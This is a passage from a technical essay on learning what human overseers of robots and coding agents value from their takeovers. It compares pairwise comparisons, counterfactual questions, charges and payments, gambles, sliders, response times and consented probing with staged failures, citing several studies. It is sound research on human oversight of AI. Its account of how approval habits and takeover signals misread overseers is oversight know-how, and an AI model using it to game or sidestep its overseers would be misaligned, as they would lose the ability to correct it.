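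A lack of interruptions is an equally unreliable sign of approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A record of interruptions alone would therefore miss about ten objections for every interruption it included. These users were early adopters, and language models classified the messages, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

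Approval rates can also misrepresent how often users object. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and reviewing them can become a habit. If users read every request, they object to 3% of the proposed actions. If they approve 40% without reading, they would object to 5%, since 0.6 × 5% = 3%. Auto mode, which replaces this manual review, is now the default on several plans. The change will probably alter how often people interrupt, even if their views about what the agent should do stay the same.

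## Observations and questions that recover more

Besides observing takeovers, a test team can ask the overseer questions, pay them, or time their decisions. Takeovers depend only on whether V(s,r) − V(s,a) exceeds t, so an extra observation helps if it combines these quantities differently or adds a quantity the team already knows.

### Comparing two of the machine's actions

Suppose the team shows the overseer two passes, a₁ and a₂, and asks which they prefer. A consistent overseer picks a₁ when

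V(s,a₁) > V(s,a₂).

This rule doesn't include the tolerance, because either answer takes the same effort, or the reference action, because the machine performed both actions. Comparisons therefore rank the accepted actions among themselves, and also the refused ones, which takeovers can't do. For example, an overseer who takes over at both 0.2 m and 0.7 m can say which is worse.

The team can also ask the overseer to compare passes from different situations. For example, takeovers don't show whether the overseer values a delivery in the rain less than one in sunshine. The team can also ask directly whether the overseer would choose one pass of the parked van at 0.4 m or two at 0.7 m. If value gaps add up, A will choose the single pass and D the two passes, but the team can use the answer without that assumption.

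When only one person is involved, A and D both always prefer more room, so consistent comparisons don't separate them, but inconsistent ones can. Suppose their errors follow a bell curve with the same noise scales as before, 0.2 for A and 0.417 for D. Both then prefer 0.8 m to 0.6 m in 84% of comparisons, but A prefers 1.0 m to 0.8 m in 84% and D in only 73%. If the team knows that A would steer at 1.5 m, it can add up such steps from 0.8 m to 1.5 m to get A's tolerance, which is 3.5 noise units.

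This calculation assumes that the overseer has the same values at a desk as on the pavement. It also requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed because, as with takeovers, knowing only that they average zero isn't enough. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a person whose attitude to risk varies from day to day, choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. This person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, yet on average values the gamble slightly more, because they like it a lot on the days when they choose it.

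### Asking what the overseer would have done

If the team asks where the overseer would have steered, A answers 1.5 m and C answers 2.0 m. Their shared boundary is at 0.8 m, so their tolerances are equivalent to 0.7 m and 1.2 m of clearance.

These tolerances are distances, not values, so B and D, who would also answer 1.5 m, still look like A.

Corrective actions supply similar information, but they start from wherever the robot is by then, whereas a question can be about an earlier moment. The answer is useful only if it describes the action the overseer actually compared with the robot's. If someone says 1.5 m because it sounds considerate but would have steered at 1.2 m, the team will estimate their tolerance at 0.7 m instead of 0.4 m.

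A machine can also decide when to ask for help, so that people don't have to watch it throughout its training. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a method for this called AIM. A person first supervises as usual. The machine then learns a score, with a target of −1 for the human's actions and +1 for its own actions wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. It requests help when the score is high and takes back control once its actions are close to the human's. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, a method that requests help when the machine is uncertain.

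However, a handover that the machine requests doesn't record the overseer's judgment. AIM's labels measure how different two actions are, not how much worse one of them is. If the human passes at 1.5 m, the labels treat a pass at 2.2 m as just as wrong as one at 0.8 m. The requested demonstrations therefore show the reference action but not the tolerance.

### Changing the cost of a takeover by a known amount

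None of these questions can distinguish A from B, whose values, tolerance and noise are all ten times A's. To tell them apart, the team needs to add something of known size.

Suppose one unit of value is worth $1. B then values clearance at $10 per metre, would steer at 1.5 m, has a tolerance of $7 and takes over below 0.8 m. Now the team charges B $2 for each takeover. The charge adds to the tolerance, so B takes over when

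15 − 10d > 7 + 2, that is, when d < 0.6.

The analyst knows the charge and sees the boundary move from 0.8 m to 0.6 m. At each boundary, the value gap equals the full cost of taking over:

V(r) − V(0.8) = t

V(r) − V(0.6) = t + 2

Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates the reference action and the tolerance, leaving V(0.8) − V(0.6) = 2. Losing 0.2 m of clearance therefore costs B $2, or 2/0.2 = $10 per metre. If the analyst also knows that B would steer at 1.5 m, they can calculate the tolerance as 10 × (1.5 − 0.8) = $7.

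A values clearance at $1 per metre and has a tolerance of $0.70. Under a $2 charge, A would take over only if the gap exceeded $2.70. Even a collision has a gap of just $1.50, so A stops taking over.

The subtraction works whether or not the overseer's values are linear, and the $10 is the average price per metre they put on clearance between 0.6 m and 0.8 m. The analyst assumes linearity only when applying that price to the stretch from 0.8 m to 1.5 m to find the tolerance. This assumption would again mislead the analyst if the overseer saw no benefit beyond 1 m. If such an overseer values clearance at $10 per metre up to 1 m and has a tolerance of $2, the charge also moves their boundary from 0.8 m to 0.6 m, and the analyst would infer a tolerance of $7.

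Payments can avoid this mistake. A payment of p for each takeover lowers the tolerance to t − p. A $2 payment moves B's boundary up to 1.0 m, which gives the price between 0.8 m and 1.0 m, and larger payments trace out the rest of the curve. Once the payment exceeds t, the overseer takes over even when the robot does exactly what they would have done, because even a gap of 0 is then larger than t − p. B starts doing this at just over $7, and the other overseer at just over $2. The team learns the tolerance this way without assuming linearity, but it has to pay for takeovers that aren't needed.

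The same idea works for an inconsistent overseer. B's noise scale is $2, so at 0.8 m the $2 charge lowers the chance of a takeover from 50% to Φ(−1) = 16%. A probit model fitted to B's log gives clearance a weight of 5 per metre and the charge a weight of −0.5 per dollar. Dividing 5 by 0.5 gives $10 per metre. For A, the weights are 5 and −5, which gives $1 per metre. If the team sets the charge at random, the charge is what economists call a special regressor, the kind of feature that Dong and Lewbel's estimators use.

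Engineers use the same technique in signal processing. Knudson, Saab and Ward (2014), in *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, study sensors that record only whether a sum of known features, each multiplied by an unknown weight, is positive. Doubling all the weights changes no sign, so the signs don't reveal the weights' overall size. They show that adding known amounts to the sums solves the problem. One of their methods treats the known amount as an extra feature whose true weight is 1. It estimates all the weights up to a common factor, then rescales them so that the extra weight equals 1, just as the analyst divides by the weight on the charge.

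Their other method needs only one fixed threshold. If the sensor's weights are random draws from a standard bell curve, the sums follow a bell curve whose spread equals the overall size of the unknown numbers. The share of sums below the threshold then gives that size. With a threshold of 2, a share of 84% means a size of 2, and 69% means a size of 4. In their guarantee for this method, halving the error takes four times as many measurements.

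A sensor adds exactly the amount its designer chose, but a person might not. B might take the charge as a hint that the team wants fewer takeovers, and treat $2 as $4. The boundary would then move to 0.4 m, and the analyst would infer a price of $5 per metre. Even an accurate price doesn't make two overseers' concerns comparable, because a dollar may matter more to one than to the other.

### Gambles with stated probabilities

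Inverse decision theory gets a scale from probabilities, but the analyst has to know them. In a staged gamble, the team can simply state them. Suppose it offers a choice between a certain pass at 0.7 m and a gamble that gives a pass at 0.2 m with probability p and a pass at 1.5 m otherwise. An overseer who cares about expected value is indifferent when

V(0.7) = p V(0.2) + (1 − p) V(1.5),

which rearranges to

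p = [V(1.5) − V(0.7)] / [V(1.5) − V(0.2)].

For A, this is 0.8/1.3 = 62%. For D, who minds very close passes much more, it is 0.76/4.33 = 18%. The tolerance doesn't enter the calculation and the unit cancels, so gambles reveal the shape of the values but can't distinguish A from B.

They also show how values change between boundaries. Overseer E, whose values rise unevenly within each step, takes over in the same cases as A, whatever the passage's width. But if the choice is between a certain pass at 1.15 m and a gamble between passes at 0.8 m and 1.5 m, A is indifferent when the chance of the closer pass is 50%, and E is indifferent when it is 0.1/0.7 = 14%.

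Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee measured people's values for money in this way in 1951. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain, they offered participants bets to accept or decline. When someone accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee treated that person as indifferent between accepting and declining, and worked out from this what the sums of money were worth to them. They drew straight lines between these values to estimate the rest, and used the remaining choices as a check. People did not always choose the option with the higher estimated value, but they did so more often when the difference was larger. The probit model predicts the same pattern for takeovers.

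Choices alone may not be enough to check the main assumption, that people weigh outcomes by the stated probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study in which the answer depended on how the analysts treated errors. The data favoured other theories when the analysts gave errors the same spread in every choice, but when they let the spread vary, no other theory improved on the expected-value rule with money measured by its worth to the person.

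### Ratings on a slider

Instead of offering gambles, the team could ask how much better one pass is than another. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider for this purpose. The middle means no preference, and the two ends, at −1 and 1, mean a strong preference for one option or the other. In their model, a user without errors sets the slider to

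(value of one option − value of the other)/β,

and leaves it at the end if the difference is β or more. The unknown β is the largest value difference among the available options, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily the user goes to the end of the scale.

Suppose the passes range from 0.2 m to 1.5 m, and the overseer reserves the end of the slider for the largest difference. When comparing 1.5 m with 0.7 m, A sets the slider to 0.62 and D sets it to 0.18, the same figures as in the gambles. B, whose β is ten times as large as A's, sets it where A does, so the slider doesn't supply a unit either. If A instead goes to the end at half the largest difference, passes at 0.7 m and 0.2 m both get a 1 when compared with 1.5 m, and the slider can't show which is worse.

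The method assumes that people use the slider evenly. If A set it to the square root of the correct figure, the answer would be 0.78 instead of 0.62. The analyst would then underestimate how much difference A sees between a close pass and a very close one.

Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider on simulated drivers who weighed ten features. They measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights, with 1 as a perfect match. For comparison, other simulated users either chose one option or answered "about equal".

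| After 20 questions | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen to be most informative | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Questions chosen at random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The simulated users followed the same model that the learning method assumed. People may not, so Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, in which a robot learned how to serve a drink. After ten questions, the slider method predicted participants' later slider answers better than the choice method did. But participants liked the behaviour each method produced about equally, and they found choosing slightly easier. Pilot trials also led the researchers to assume errors 3.5 times as large as in the simulation, which they take as a sign that the model may be inaccurate.

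The participants had written down their preferences beforehand to encourage consistent answers. Overseers who haven't thought about their preferences would probably use the slider less consistently.

### How long the overseer takes to decide

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* (Chabris, Laibson, Morris and co-authors) tested how much information response times contain. Participants chose between money now and more money later. The researchers estimated how heavily people discounted the future, once from their choices and once from their response times alone, and got nearly identical results.

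A standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a barrier. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version. The evidence drifts at a rate u, the difference in value between the two options, and the person decides when it reaches a or −a. A cautious person has a larger a. If we score a choice as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, then

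average choice = tanh(au)

average decision time = (a/u) tanh(au),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives u/a. Choice frequencies alone give au, so the value difference and the caution stay mixed together. With both results, the analyst can multiply au by u/a to get u², and so find u and a separately. The unit is still a convention, because the model sets the size of the random fluctuations to 1.

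With a = 1, the formulas give:

| Value difference u | Picks the better option | Average decision time | Information from the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Between u = 2 and u = 3, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost a third. The last column shows the weight that a choice carries in the estimate. If the analyst also uses the decision times, every decision in this table carries a weight of at least 0.33. Timing is therefore most useful for actions far from the boundary, where takeovers alone reveal little. For example, A takes over almost every time at both 0.4 m and 0.2 m but should decide faster at 0.2 m.

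For a takeover, u is the value gap minus the tolerance, so response times don't separate the two, and A and C still look alike. The team also needs to know when the decision began, which is hard to say if a robot drifts slowly towards someone. When the overseer doesn't take over, there is no response to time. Asking the overseer to approve or refuse each action gives every decision a known start and a response to time.

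The 2024 paper tested its method on three sets of human choices and response times. Using the response times consistently reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option. However, the researchers fitted the diffusion model to each participant and then used it to simulate new answers. The test therefore shows how much response times help if the model is right.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, that people decide faster when the momentary difference in value is larger. They prove that if one option has been chosen at least as often as the other by every deadline, whether by many people or by one person choosing repeatedly, its average value is at least as high. They don't need to know how the errors are distributed.

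This can rule out the strange errors of +2 and −4.45 from earlier, which explained A's 69% takeover rate at 0.7 m even with a gap 1 below the tolerance. With those errors, the momentary difference would be +1 when A takes over and −5.45 when A doesn't, so A would approve much faster than A refuses. If refusals are ahead at every deadline instead, the gap must be at least as large as the tolerance.

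*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows that an analyst who knows exactly how decision time depends on the momentary difference can recover the whole distribution of those differences. Without response times, the analyst learns only the share on each side of zero. Slow decisions also show how many people are close to indifferent, and hence how many would change their minds if circumstances changed slightly. Benkert and colleagues used this to predict which groups would respond more strongly to a treatment, and were right in most comparisons. A test team could use it to predict whose takeovers a small charge would affect most.

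Response time is a poor measure of preference strength when attention varies. An overseer who approves every prompt out of habit answers quickly, so the model would treat habit as strong approval. One who stops to read a text message would seem undecided. The 2024 paper suggests using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

### Probing instead of watching

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares watching a person with testing them. In its setup, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. An AI system sees only the choices and tries to infer whether the user perceives the results accurately.

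Suppose two options succeed 50% and 75% of the time, but the user overlooks a fifth of all successes. To that user, the options seem to succeed 40% and 60% of the time. An accurate user whose options succeed 40% and 60% of the time would make each choice with exactly the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that no record of choices, however long, is enough to distinguish the two users. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user were right half the time, the rate expected by chance.

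They then consider confirmation bias, in which a user is more likely to dismiss a failure the surer they already were that the option was good. The system can test for this by making the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An accurate user learns from the failures and switches, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced choices and failures were enough to make the two types of user behave differently about 90% of the time. Letting users choose freely took 27 rounds, but reduced the average number of forced failures for an accurate user from 16.1 to 9.6.

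These two results are about different biases. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. They also show that forced failures can't distinguish a user who overlooks successes from an accurate user, because both notice every failure. Forced successes would at least affect the two users differently, since the biased user would miss a fifth of them. A probe has to change something that the candidates respond to differently, as the $2 charge does for overseers A and B.

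A test like the forced failures might have the robot pass a dummy too closely several times, to see whether an overseer who trusts it notices. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to. The team could announce that some passes will be staged, but overseers might then watch more closely than usual.

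### Risk, effort and answers that differ from behaviour

The robot has to cross a boundary to find it from takeovers. A charge makes this more dangerous, because the robot must come within 0.6 m of someone to find B's new boundary. A payment moves the boundary outwards, so the robot never has to come closer than 0.8 m. Comparisons, gambles and ratings can use videos, which put nobody at risk.

The most informative questions often take the longest to answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* simulated a learner with a fixed amount of the person's time. Concentrating on near-ties did worse than spreading the questions more widely, partly because near-ties take longer to decide and partly because the learner doesn't know in advance which pairs are close. This qualifies the advice to test near the boundary, which is based on the number of passes rather than the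 time they take.

People's answers can also depend on how the team collects them. Suppose 30% of overseers stop a pass at 0.8 m when the robot continues unless stopped, but 60% refuse to approve the same pass when the robot waits for approval. The share who really object may differ from both figures. Benkert and colleagues use response times to recover the true share. They assume that the two defaults sway an indifferent person equally, in opposite directions, and that this person decides equally fast under both. When they checked the method on data that also included a neutral version of the question, its prediction was very accurate.

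A team can use one kind of question to check another. If the charge and the stated reference action imply a tolerance of $7, but the overseer takes over from a perfect pass for $3, the values may not be linear, or the overseer may not steer where they say. The team can't tell from the disagreement which answer to trust.

| Query | Unknown it resolves | Main assumption | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
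| Which of these two actions is better? | Order of actions, without the tolerance; with noise, relative sizes of gaps | The same values guide comparisons and takeovers; for sizes, a known error shape | One answer per pair; videos suffice |
| What would you have done? | Reference action; with the boundary, the tolerance in metres | The stated action is the one they compare with | Interrupts the overseer |
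| Would you still take over with a known charge or payment? | Unit of value and noise scale; with the reference action, the tolerance | Money adds to the tolerance and changes nothing else; linearity if the analyst extrapolates | Money; charges allow closer passes |
| Would you accept this gamble? | Shape of the values | People weigh outcomes by the stated probabilities | Questions that are hard to answer |
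| How much better is it, on a slider? | Relative sizes of gaps | People use the scale evenly and don't reach its end too soon | Slightly harder than choosing |
| How long did the decision take? | Strength of clear preferences; their direction without a known error shape | Stronger preferences produce faster decisions; steady attention | No extra answer, but a clear starting moment |
| What do you do after a staged failure? | Whether the overseer dismisses bad news | The bias takes the assumed form | Frustration and lost trust; needs consent |
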